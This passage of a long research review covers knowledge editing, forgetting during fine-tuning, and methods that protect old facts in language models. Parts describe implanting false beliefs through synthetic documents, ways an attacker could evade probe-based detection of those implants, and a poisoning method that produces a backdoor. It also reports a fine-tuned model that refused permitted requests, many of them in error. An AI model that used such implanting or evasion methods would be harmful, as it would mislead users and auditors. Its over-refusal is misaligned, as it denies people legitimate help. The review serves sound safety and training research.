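| 2 | 66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 27.3 |

Plots of the model's internal patterns showed the ring breaking up as the distance grew, which the researchers call representation shattering. The damage depended on how far the new answer was from the place the structure assigned to it. Contradiction alone cannot explain why some edits did more damage than others, because every edit in the table contradicted a fact the model had learned.

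A more distant answer also requires a larger change to the layer's output, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the change's size from the effect of its poor fit. Another result suggests that the harm also depends on the model's original answer. When the researchers used ROME to correct facts the model had got wrong, accuracy on other facts fell by about 22 points. These corrections did more harm than false answers one place away, even though they fitted the true circle perfectly. Perhaps some of the model's errors were far from the truth, so correcting them also moved an item a long way.

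Holton and colleagues found the opposite in people and networks, where a small change of rule interfered more than a large one. But those learners could build separate patterns for the new rule during training. ROME edits the model in a single step and has to fit the new answer into an existing layer.

The effect also appears in a real language model. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT on Llama 3 8B to change what the model had learned about the order of the months. For example, the month eight months after January is September, and the edits changed this to August, July or June, which are one, two or three places away. They made 36 edits at each distance. The further the edits moved the months, the more the ring of months in the model's internal patterns broke up and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The decline was gradual, without the sudden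 drop between one and two places that the small model showed.

Distance could also make a new fact harder to insert. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, defined how "perplexing" a new answer is by how improbable the model finds it before the edit:

Perplexingness = −log *P*_before(new answer)

They measured an edit's failure in the same way, using the probability after the edit. Some of their edits stayed within a category, such as "a British Shorthair is a kind of dog", and others crossed a more basic boundary, such as "a cat is a kind of plant". The table shows the correlation between perplexingness and failure for 2,000 CounterFact edits:

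| Model | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All the correlations are positive, but those for ROME and MEMIT are close to zero in GPT-J, the largest of the three models. Neither method shows a significant correlation in that model on the 198 edits about categories.

Part of the correlation also comes from the measure itself. If an edit made every new answer exactly ten times more probable, perplexingness and failure would correlate perfectly, even though plausible and implausible answers had gained equally. The results therefore show that improbable answers often remain less probable after an edit, but not that edits raise their probability by a smaller factor.

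Ge and colleagues found no significant link between an edit's success and how strongly the model had held the original answer. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024), by contrast, reports that popular facts, which models memorise better, are harder to edit robustly. The two results are compatible if a well-known fact is easy to suppress in one sentence but likely to return in others.

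### Changing a belief with documents

Formulas for editing a model change what it says about one subject, while real knowledge supports many conclusions. Synthetic document fine-tuning tries to make a new claim support conclusions in the same way by training the model on many invented texts that treat the claim as true. Anthropic researchers published a version in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues developed it further in experiments on false facts, such as a different law of gravity.

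Slocum and colleagues start with a description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model then proposes kinds of document, such as news articles or textbooks, and specific documents of each kind. It writes these documents and revises them. The 40,000 documents for one claim contain about 20 million tokens and cost between $16 and $80 to generate, depending on the model used. Most claims took hold after far fewer documents, typically 2,000 to 10,000.

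One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To test whether a model had absorbed it, the researchers asked for code to run a smart oven, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentioned the claim, but hotter ovens would affect the answer to each. "Belief depth" is the researchers' term for how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They judge it by whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

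One study compared document training with two other methods, persuasive system prompts and the model-editing method AlphaEdit, on 24 false claims. Prompted models also used the claims in related tasks but, unlike models trained on documents, often abandoned them when told to reason from first principles. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It sometimes implanted one part of a claim but never a coherent whole, and making more edits per claim did not help.

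The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed to edit links between a subject and a short answer. The researchers had to split each description into single sentences, many of which still had long, complicated subjects. But facts about the world often have such subjects, so this difficulty is also a limitation of the method.

The implanted claims withstood considerable scrutiny. Longer reasoning in Qwen3-32B had little effect on them, and the model reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered that 450°F was better. The claims held at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones.

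Training on the documents worked even when each one began with a notice that its contents were false. These notices weakened only the most extreme claims. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no difference. But when the model was trained on chats in which it had instructions to pretend that a claim was true, it did not carry the claim over into ordinary use.

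Researchers now also use this kind of training to teach more than single facts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, which describes how the models should behave, before training the behaviour itself. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which version of the Model Spec the documents discussed.

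### Are plausible falsehoods easier to implant and harder to detect?

The experiments on implanted facts raise a safety concern. If false claims that fit what a model has learned are both easier to implant and harder to find afterwards, the most believable errors would be the most dangerous. A developer could introduce such an error by accident, or an attacker could do so on purpose.

The first half of that statement is fairly well supported. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the unmodified model assigned to each false claim relative to the true one. Across the 24 claims, this relative probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well a claim took hold, on most measures. The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility predicted this less well. Additional and more varied documents helped most with the most extreme claims.

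Some of this success is less impressive than it looks. Many of the claims about the period after the training data ended denied surprising events that had really happened, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The unmodified model often already gave the false answer, because it was the more likely guess. These claims also contradicted nothing the model had learned. The clearest evidence about replacing existing facts therefore comes from claims about slightly earlier events, which conflicted with the training data. Training also instilled these claims well.

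The researchers tested detection with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. This reversal was largely absent only for the most extreme claims.

The researchers then tested the false claims more strictly. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and included in the test 20 facts the model had learned normally. They trained new probes specifically to separate true from false, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

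This supports the second half of the concern, but the evidence covers very few facts in each category and only one fairly small model. It also shows only that simple probes of this kind failed. Even when the probes succeeded, they may not always have been detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the researchers think the probes detected this.

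The same quirk made some facts easy to find without looking inside the model. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a model often named the implanted one. The training could also make a model bring up the topic where it was irrelevant, such as mentioning a particular drug for the disease ALS in response to a question about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary text and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix considerably reduced these irrelevant mentions. An attacker could take the same steps and also avoid describing the claim as surprising.

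An auditor with access to the weights can look for signs of tampering instead of signs of disbelief, so a plausible claim does not have the same advantage. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one change that ROME makes can reveal which layer it edited and what kind of fact it changed. Comparing a model with its original version can also expose training on documents. Slocum and colleagues found traces of the implanted topic in the difference between the two models' activity, even on unrelated text. But this comparison requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

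Success is also hard to define. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a blog post that replicates some of the Anthropic results, argues that models have no clear-cut beliefs to check, only tendencies that resemble belief. For instance, the model used the false law of gravity in calculations but rejected it when reviewing a text. Whether the law counts as implanted depends on which of these behaviors matters more.

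Another approach is to screen facts before training on them. Clemente and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether a statement was familiar to GPT-2, novel, or in conflict with what it had learned. The best classifier for the unmodified model used only the model's output probabilities and was right 98% of the time. Such a filter could catch many false statements, but it would also flag true corrections. It would offer little protection against a plausible lie about a recent event, because it would classify the lie as novel, not conflicting.

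## Protecting old knowledge while teaching new facts

Developers who use ordinary training instead of model-editing formulas need other ways to preserve what a model has learned. They can mix old material into the training, penalise changes in the model's answers, train the model on its own text, or update only a few weights.

### Replaying the most similar items

The network in the penguin test had only eight living things to rehearse. A brain has no time to replay everything it knows after each new experience, and a developer cannot repeat a model's whole pretraining for every new batch of facts. In the sparrowhawk simulations, the network forgot a lot about other birds but nothing about plants, which suggested that replaying only items similar to the new one might be enough. *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning* (Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton,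 2022) tested this idea.

They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. They trained a network with one hidden layer on eight of the classes, leaving out boots and bags, until it classified 87% of test pictures correctly. Then they taught it boots:

1. They showed the network pictures from every class and averaged its internal activity for each class.
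2. They calculated the cosine between the average for boots and the average for each old class. Sneakers and sandals were the most similar.
3. They drew old pictures at random, taking more from the classes most similar to boots.
4. They trained the network on these pictures together with a somewhat larger number of boots than of any single old class.

The table compares this method with four others. It shows the share of test pictures the network classified correctly after training:

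| Training pictures | Number per epoch | Boots | Sneakers and sandals | Other old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots only | 6,000 | 100% | 1% | 3% |
| Every picture of every class | 54,000 | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| Equal samples of every class | 350 | 82% | 91% | 84% |
| Extra boots, old classes in equal amounts | 350 | 93% | 79% | 80% |
| Extra boots, old classes weighted by similarity | 350 | 94% | 91% | 84% |

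With similarity weighting, 350 pictures per epoch worked as well as 54,000. Training took twice as many epochs, so it used about 77 times fewer pictures in total.

Equal samples of 350 pictures protected the old classes just as well, because sneakers look so alike that a few can stand in for thousands, so most of this saving did not come from the weighting. The weighting let the network train on the extra pictures of boots it needed to learn the new class well, without forgetting the other shoes.

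The method also worked in deeper networks trained on colour photographs. It saved more when the new class resembled fewer old ones. A network that had learned animals and vehicles learned "car" with about 49 times fewer pictures than full replay, compared with 31 times fewer for "cat", which resembled more of the old classes. When Saxena and colleagues added ten classes of handwritten digits to the clothes, the saving for boots roughly doubled. This is encouraging for a learner with very broad knowledge, since most of what it knows has little to do with any one new item. But the method still needs a store of old examples.

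### Replay in language models

Facts are less interchangeable than pictures of sneakers, because training a model on where Milan is does little to help it remember where Turin is. Half of the training set that Kaplan and colleagues used consisted of facts the model could already recall reliably, yet the model still forgot other such facts. Replay may therefore protect mainly the facts it includes.

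Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, tested replay on Llama 3 8B. They trained the model on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it knew them all, then trained it on a second data set and tested it on the first 2,000 again. The first set was either obscure facts from PopQA, trivia questions from TriviaQA, or random strings of eight characters paired with other random strings.

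The model forgot most when the second data set also consisted of facts. On average, it kept 47% of the PopQA facts, 40% of the trivia and 14% of the random strings. When the second set was mathematics, code or chat, it kept 58% of the PopQA facts, 58% of the trivia and 39% of the random strings. Similarity between names doesn't fully explain the forgetting, because the random strings look nothing like the names of real people and places, yet training on facts about real things made the model forget most of them. It may have forgotten them easily because it had learned them only recently and had nothing else to connect them to.

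Chen and colleagues then mixed a tenth of the first set into the second round of training, a method called replay. When the second set was not factual, replay raised the share of random strings the model kept from about 40% to 84%. The model saw only a tenth of the strings again, so many of the others must still have been stored in its weights but become hard to retrieve. Replay was less effective when the second set was factual.

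The researchers got better results without replaying any of the old facts. Their method, REMIX (Random and Generic Data Mixing), adds random sequences of English words to the first round and general text from a web collection to the second. The table shows the share of the first set that the model kept, averaged over three factual data sets in the second round:

| Method | Random strings | PopQA | TriviaQA |
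|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 17.8% | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Replay of a tenth of the first set | 41.6% | 64.8% | 57.8% |
| REMIX | 67.4% | 85.7% | 88.4% |

The comparison favours REMIX, which added two pieces of other text per fact in each round, far more than the replay condition did. The effect of each kind of text also depended on the round in which it was added. General text in the first round made later forgetting worse, as did random words in the second. In a different model, Mistral 7B, the PopQA and trivia facts were much more stable even without REMIX, and REMIX slightly lowered the share of trivia facts the model kept.

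To explain why unrelated text can help, Chen and colleagues consider a single small training step on new data *B*. The error on the old facts *A* changes by about

−η ∇*L*_B · ∇*L*_A

Here η is the learning rate, and each gradient ∇*L* lists how the error on one data set changes with each weight. If the product of the gradients is negative, a step that helps with *B* increases the error on *A*. Mixing in other text changes the direction of the step and can reduce the conflict. This is only an intuition, because a model that has just learned *A* perfectly has a gradient for *A* close to zero. Most of the forgetting must therefore come from effects that the approximation leaves out.

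Losing facts from pretraining is a bigger concern for developers. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new facts, then checked whether it still knew others it had known from the start. It kept about 30% of those from PopQA and 26% from TriviaQA. When they mixed in text from scientific papers, it kept 59% and 63%. A developer without access to the original pretraining data can therefore use ordinary text as a partial substitute.

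But when the fine-tuning data was chat, the same mixture reduced the share of known facts that the model answered correctly, from 47% to 19% on PopQA and from 57% to 26% on TriviaQA. The test accepted only exact matches with the expected answer, so some of the drop may reflect a change in how the model phrased its answers.

Zucchet and colleagues also tried replay in their small model trained on invented biographies. When they mixed biographies of some of the original people into the fine-tuning data, the model recovered part of what it had lost. The paper is inconsistent about whether replay also reduced the sudden collapse at the start, but either way the protection was incomplete.

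None of these experiments selected old facts by their similarity to the new ones. Key overlap would be a natural measure of that similarity. A developer teaching a model about Bergadena, for example, could use the model's internal patterns to identify facts about Milan as worth rehearsing. The results with pictures make this worth testing, although the developer might need to rehearse many more facts, because rehearsing each one protects little else.

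### Ending with familiar facts

The timing of familiar facts in training may matter as much as their number. In a method they call KnownPatch, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model first only on facts about people it had never seen, and then on a small number of facts it already knew. For comparison, they trained another model on the same examples in random order.

When familiar facts made up 20% of the data, the model that saw them last did almost as well on known people as a model trained only on familiar facts, and slightly better on questions about the real world. Putting familiar facts last helped even when they made up only 5% of the data. It also helped with attributes that the final examples did not cover, such as universities.

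Dang and colleagues conclude that the method does more than rehearse particular facts. Attention to people's names, which had weakened during training on unknown facts, increased again after the final examples. Zucchet and colleagues, however, found that their model's attention patterns changed very little while it forgot. They also reproduced the main features of the forgetting in a small network with no attention layers. The two groups used different models and kinds of training, so both could be right about their own models. But restoring attention is unlikely to fix forgetting in every model.

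The standard training in these experiments lasted three epochs, but a model needed around 20 to learn most of the unknown facts, so it is unclear how much the model had learned. KnownPatch may therefore be most useful when unfamiliar facts have entered the training data by accident. A developer who wants the model to keep the new facts would have to check that the final examples do not erase them.

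### When people learn better without mixing

People do not always need interleaving to keep what they already know, and it can even make learning harder. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* (Beukers, Collin and colleagues, 2024), participants read 200 short stories, each set in one of two cafés, and repeatedly guessed what would happen next. The same events occurred in both cafés, but an event that led to one outcome in the first café led to the opposite outcome in the second. Nobody told the participants that the café mattered.

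One group read the stories in blocks of 40 from the same café, while the other alternated strictly between the two cafés. Both groups then read a final 40 stories in random order. In this final part, the group trained in blocks guessed correctly 88% of the time and the alternating group 59%, with chance at 50%. A repeat experiment gave 90% and 65%.

A standard recurrent neural network showed the reverse pattern. It learned both cafés when the stories alternated, but when they came in blocks, each new block overwrote what the network had learned from the previous one.

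To explain the human result, Beukers and colleagues propose that people start a separate schema when their predictions suddenly fail. Moving to a new block causes a run of surprises, which signals that different rules now apply. When the stories alternate from the beginning, people have no firm expectations that could fail, so they may form one muddled schema for both cafés. If this explanation is right, people should learn less when the alternating stories come before the blocks, and a further experiment found that they did.

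Ordinary fine-tuning gives a language model no such way to set aside separate weights when the rules change, so the human result is a poor reason to stop mixing data when training models. The result does suggest that mixing compensates for something the network lacks, and that a network able to separate conflicting material might need less mixing.

Mixing can also have unwanted effects in language models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned training data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean, contrasting data. Developers who use replay still need to check where their training data comes from, and a safety test of one data set alone may not reveal what a model will learn from the mixture.

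### Penalising changes in the output

Instead of rehearsing old facts, a developer can discourage the model from changing its answers more than necessary. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy as the "teacher". They then trained the model, now the "student", on known and unknown facts together, adding a penalty to the usual error:

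*L* = *L*_task + λ*L*_distill

*L*_distill = average of τ² KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

*L*_task is the ordinary error in predicting the training text. The average covers every position in that text. At each position, *q* is the teacher's probabilities for the next token and *p* is the student's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*), is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature τ adjusts both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and values below 1 give more weight to likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

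A model can learn a new answer even though the penalty pulls it back towards the old ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that τ = 1 and the teacher gives a 1% probability that Bergadena is in Greece. The total error is smallest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and complete certainty about Greece, which puts Greece at 50.5%. The other countries share the rest in the same proportions as before. Greece is now the most likely answer, so the model gets the question right, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing Greece's probability towards 100%.

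In the main experiment, accuracy on other well-known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak with this method, compared with 15 points in ordinary fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at a similar pace, and its final accuracy on them was less than 1.5 points lower.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested several methods that limit changes to the weights. One penalised the squared distance from the saved copy. Another, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), is meant to protect the weights that matter most for earlier learning. A third, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In the same setting, these methods left accuracy on the other known facts between 78% and 84%, close to the result of ordinary fine-tuning, while self-distillation left it at 91%.

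The associative-memory account suggests that the harm comes through the scores of possible answers, which a penalty on outputs acts on directly. A simple penalty on weights treats all changes of the same size alike, so it discourages a harmless change as much as one that moves Milan towards Greece. A weak penalty lets the harmful change through, while a strong one prevents the model from learning the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues found this trade-off when they increased the penalty on squared distance.

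The penalty on outputs also protected facts that were not in the training data. Overlap between related facts probably helps, because keeping most of the model's answers about one city stable also limits the change in its answers about similar cities.

Chen and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they penalised divergence from an earlier model's outputs. The model kept 17.5% of the random strings, 40.7% of the PopQA facts and 38.9% of the trivia, about the same as or worse than with no protection. The training data may explain the difference, since half of Kaplan's data was familiar and Chen's second round contained only unfamiliar facts. The penalty only compares outputs on the text it is given, and outputs on unfamiliar questions may contain little information about what the model needs to preserve. If so, self-distillation works best with replay. This explanation needs a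 direct test, because the studies also tried to protect different kinds of facts, recently learned ones in Chen's case and ones from pretraining in Kaplan's.

### Training without learning the facts

Sometimes a developer wants to change how a model responds and does not want it to learn new facts at all. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the attention layers can achieve this:

| Layers trained | New facts learned | Known facts in the training data | Other known facts |
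|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1% | 95% | 93% |
| Feed-forward only | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| All layers | 95% | 99% | 78% |

With the feed-forward layers frozen, the model learned to answer in the right format but learned almost none of the new facts. It avoided forgetting because it had stored almost nothing that could interfere with the old facts. Freezing these layers is therefore no use for updating a model's knowledge, but it is a convenient way to teach a style, especially when nobody has checked which facts in the examples are new to the model.

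To test both remedies on more realistic data, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. They measured the quality of the model's responses by how often a judge model preferred them in a test called AlpacaEval, and separately tested facts that the model had known beforehand:

| Training | Responses preferred | Accuracy on known facts | Drop from peak, in points |
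|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 |

The peak, about 87%, is the highest accuracy on known facts in any run. Accuracy can rise above its starting level because the model gets better at answering questions. Ordinary fine-tuning did less damage here than in the experiment with bare facts, where half of the examples were unknown. Self-distillation protected the known facts without making the responses worse. Training only the attention layers protected them slightly better but made the responses somewhat worse.

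### Learning from the model's own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on text that someone else wrote. In on-policy learning, which reinforcement learning usually uses, the model writes its own answers during training and learns from feedback on them. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and linked this to how close the trained model's outputs stay to those of the original.

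Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers, which a developer with a folder of new documents may not have. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get around this by using one model in two roles. The teacher sees a question together with an example answer or a relevant text, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and at each token, training moves its probabilities towards those of the teacher:

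*L* = KL(*p*(answer | question) ‖ *p*(answer | question, example))

The formula gives the basic version of SDFT, but reversing the order of the two distributions worked better in practice. Kaplan's teacher is a copy of the model from before it was trained on the new fact, and it limits how much the student changes. In SDFT, the teacher is the same model as the student but has the new fact in its prompt, and the student is trained to match how the teacher uses that fact.

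The target therefore stays close to the way the model already writes. On a task of choosing software tools, a model trained on expert answers had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.26 from the original, compared with 0.68 for the SDFT teacher. The teacher also solved every example, while the same model without the expert answers solved 42%.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on facts using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that occurred in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Some test questions were directly about a disaster. Others depended on the new facts but didn't name an event, such as one about which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

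| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The new facts became almost as usable as if the model had the article in front of it. But the researchers measured forgetting after teaching the model skills, such as using tools and answering medical questions, and not after teaching it these facts. SDFT improved the skills without a significant loss on general tests, while ordinary fine-tuning caused considerable losses. No one has yet tested whether SDFT would also stop new facts about one earthquake from disturbing what the model knows about another.

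The method also used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took about four times as long, because the model has to write answers during training. Its success depends on how well the model can use its prompt. In tests on science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from teachers that had a text, even though the students had none.

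Later work has tried to adjust how strongly the teacher influences the student. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that the original method favours learning over stability because it treats the teacher's answer as a complete target rather than as a direction to move in. *MixSD* (2026) applies self-distillation to adding facts, and uses the pretrained model's probabilities to limit harmful changes.

### Updating a few memory slots

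Another approach is to store new facts in weights that old knowledge rarely uses. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object to replay as a long-term solution because a model that keeps learning has to rehearse more and more material. Their model of 1.3 billion weights has a memory layer in place of one feed-forward layer. This layer has a million slots, and each token uses only a tiny fraction of them.

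Some slots are useful for almost any text, for example because they help with grammar, so changing them would do widespread damage. To find the slots that are specific to a new fact, the researchers borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. The score of slot *i* is

(*c*ᵢ / Σ*c*) × ln[(*B* + 1) / (*b*ᵢ + 1)]

Here *c*ᵢ is how often the current training batch uses the slot, and Σ*c* is the total for all slots. *B* = 1,000 is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and *b*ᵢ is how many of those batches use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 10% of the current use but is used in all 1,000 ordinary batches. The logarithm is then zero, and so is the score. A second slot that accounts for 2% of the current use but is used in nine ordinary batches scores about 0.09, so training would update it and not the first.

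Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, updating only the 500 highest-scoring memory slots at each step. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The model's score fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of a similar model and 71% after LoRA. The model with memory slots learned the new facts at least as well.

Choosing which slots to update was essential, because updating every slot that the new facts used still caused catastrophic forgetting. The methods used different optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes. Sparse updating still forgot less when the methods used the same optimiser, but part of its lead came from switching to a simpler one.

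Like the sparse patterns of the hippocampus, separate slots reduce interference but may also limit what the model can learn from similar facts. Most existing models also lack memory layers, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models. It reports that these models learned quickly from TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions with minimal forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning taught the model little and severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

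## Designing the training text for new facts

Developers can also change the training text, and the right change depends on whether they want the model to retain the facts in it. A model learning to write short biographies doesn't need to retain facts about the people in the examples, so the safest examples contain only facts it has already learned. If developers are teaching a hospital's procedures, they want the model to retain the facts and be able to use them, so the text should connect those facts to one another and to what the model has already learned.

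### Choosing familiar examples

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) made an early case for choosing examples by familiarity in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They found that fine-tuning on a fact can do harm even if the model saw that fact in pretraining. In a simulation, they pretrained a small model on facts about subjects from very common to very rare, until it could complete all of them. Copies fine-tuned on questions about the most common subjects were then about 10% better at answering other questions than copies fine-tuned on the rarest.

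The researchers repeated the comparison on a real language model with two sets of questions whose answers were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One set asked about well-known subjects such as Chrysler, and the other about obscure ones such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had different answers. The model scored 44.5% after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones.

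Ghosal and colleagues propose that an obscure name gives the model little help, so it reduces its training error by relying on the type of question, for example by guessing "actor" for anyone's occupation. Attention moves from the name to the rest of the question. Because every question about occupations shares those words, the model then attends less to every name. Dang and colleagues later measured the same loss of attention after training on unknown facts.

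For a transformer with one layer, Ghosal and colleagues proved that this can happen. They define the salience of a fact as

*S* = *u*(answer)ᵀ *W* *k*(subject)

which has the same form as an answer's score in the associative memory. The model gives a wrong answer once its attention to the name falls to *d*/*S* or below, where *d* is a constant. A fact with half the salience therefore needs twice as much attention to survive. This fits a result that looks odd at first: training on famous subjects helped most on questions about less famous ones. A random half of the examples worked almost as well as the most familiar half, so some familiar examples seem to offset much of the harm from the others.

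Selecting by familiarity leaves much of the data unused. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to recover some of it in stages. They sorted about 169,000 questions into SLiCK's four categories, trained Qwen2 7B only on those it sometimes answered correctly, and then sorted all the questions again. About 11% of the WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions had moved up at least one category, although the model had not trained on them. But when the researchers sorted the questions twice with the original model, about 5% moved up by chance, so nearly half of the apparent improvement may be noise.

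The second stage used the questions that were now MaybeKnown, along with a fifth of those that were now HighlyKnown. Test accuracy rose from 29.9% to 33.0% in the first stage and to 33.8% in the second, and further rounds did not raise it further. With Llama 3 8B, the second stage added 0.4 points. This is a small improvement for a method that tests every question many times.

### Removing the unfamiliar parts

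A long answer usually mixes facts that are familiar to a model with facts that aren't, so dropping whole examples is wasteful. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared ways of removing only the unfamiliar claims. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B on 3,468 prompts and answers from OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations.

Their main method, Recall Rewrite, works on one answer at a time:

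1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits the answer into single claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the model that is going to be trained answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it.
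4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it writes a refusal instead.

For Qwen, this removed 21% of the claims that needed knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals.

The other methods judge familiarity differently. UNITcut removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. FLAME replaces the human answer with one that the model wrote itself, on the assumption that it will only write what it knows. Evidence Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues also introduced, starts from the model's own answer too but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. The table shows what happened when the fine-tuned Qwen models wrote biographies of 500 people:

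| Training answers | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNITcut | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME didn't help, probably because a model's own answers already contain invented claims. Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but it also halved the supported ones, and for half of the people the model declined to write an answer. UNITcut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. The better choice between these two depends on how much harm a false statement does. I expect most developers would accept Recall Rewrite's refusals in a medical assistant, but probably not in a trivia game.

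Becker and colleagues also tested whether familiarity itself made the difference. They kept the prompts and the 302 refusals the same and changed only the claims in the other answers. When all the training claims that needed knowledge were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half of those training claims were known and 39.1% when none were. Replacing only half of the unknown claims therefore helped very little. The model trained only on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the one trained only on unknown claims declined 4. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that examples of admitting ignorance work only if they match what the model doesn't know. The training answers with no known claims were also shorter, which the researchers could not avoid.

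The Recall Rewrite model was also cautious where caution didn't help. On RefuNQ, a test that mixes real questions with questions about things that don't exist, it refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% with ordinary fine-tuning, but 37% of its refusals were mistakes, up from 32%. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Processing the 3,468 examples cost about $44, so a million would cost nearly $13,000 at the same rate.

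A developer can also leave the text alone and change how much the model learns from its doubtful parts. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, give each sentence of the training answers a risk score, which also reflects the risk of earlier sentences it depends on. They then add a second term to the usual training error:

*L* = *L*_SFT + λ*L*_comp

When the model gives probability *p* to a risky factual word, *L*_comp includes the term −ln(1 − *p*), multiplied by the risk. This term grows steeply as *p* approaches 1, so it discourages certainty. It applies only if the word would still be the model's first choice after losing some of its probability.

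On three base models, PRISM raised the average score on factual tests by 0.5 to 2.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Two of the three tests gave the model retrieved passages to answer from, and the third checked whether its text agreed with a reference. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether PRISM stops a model from inventing answers when it must rely on its weights alone.

### Learning the facts first, then removing them

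Instead of deleting the unfamiliar facts, a developer can make them familiar before teaching the skill. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, call their version of this Prereq-Tune. It uses two LoRA modules, which a developer can attach to a model or take off:

1. The knowledge module learns every fact that the training examples will need, such as that John Estes was born in 1987. Each fact appears in about 15 different wordings.
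2. With the knowledge module attached and frozen, the skill module learns the task, such as writing a biography of Estes.
3. The developer removes the knowledge module and keeps the skill module.

In the second step the model has already learned the answer, so training does not push it to guess. It can reduce its error by recalling the answer, which is the behavior the developer wants to preserve.

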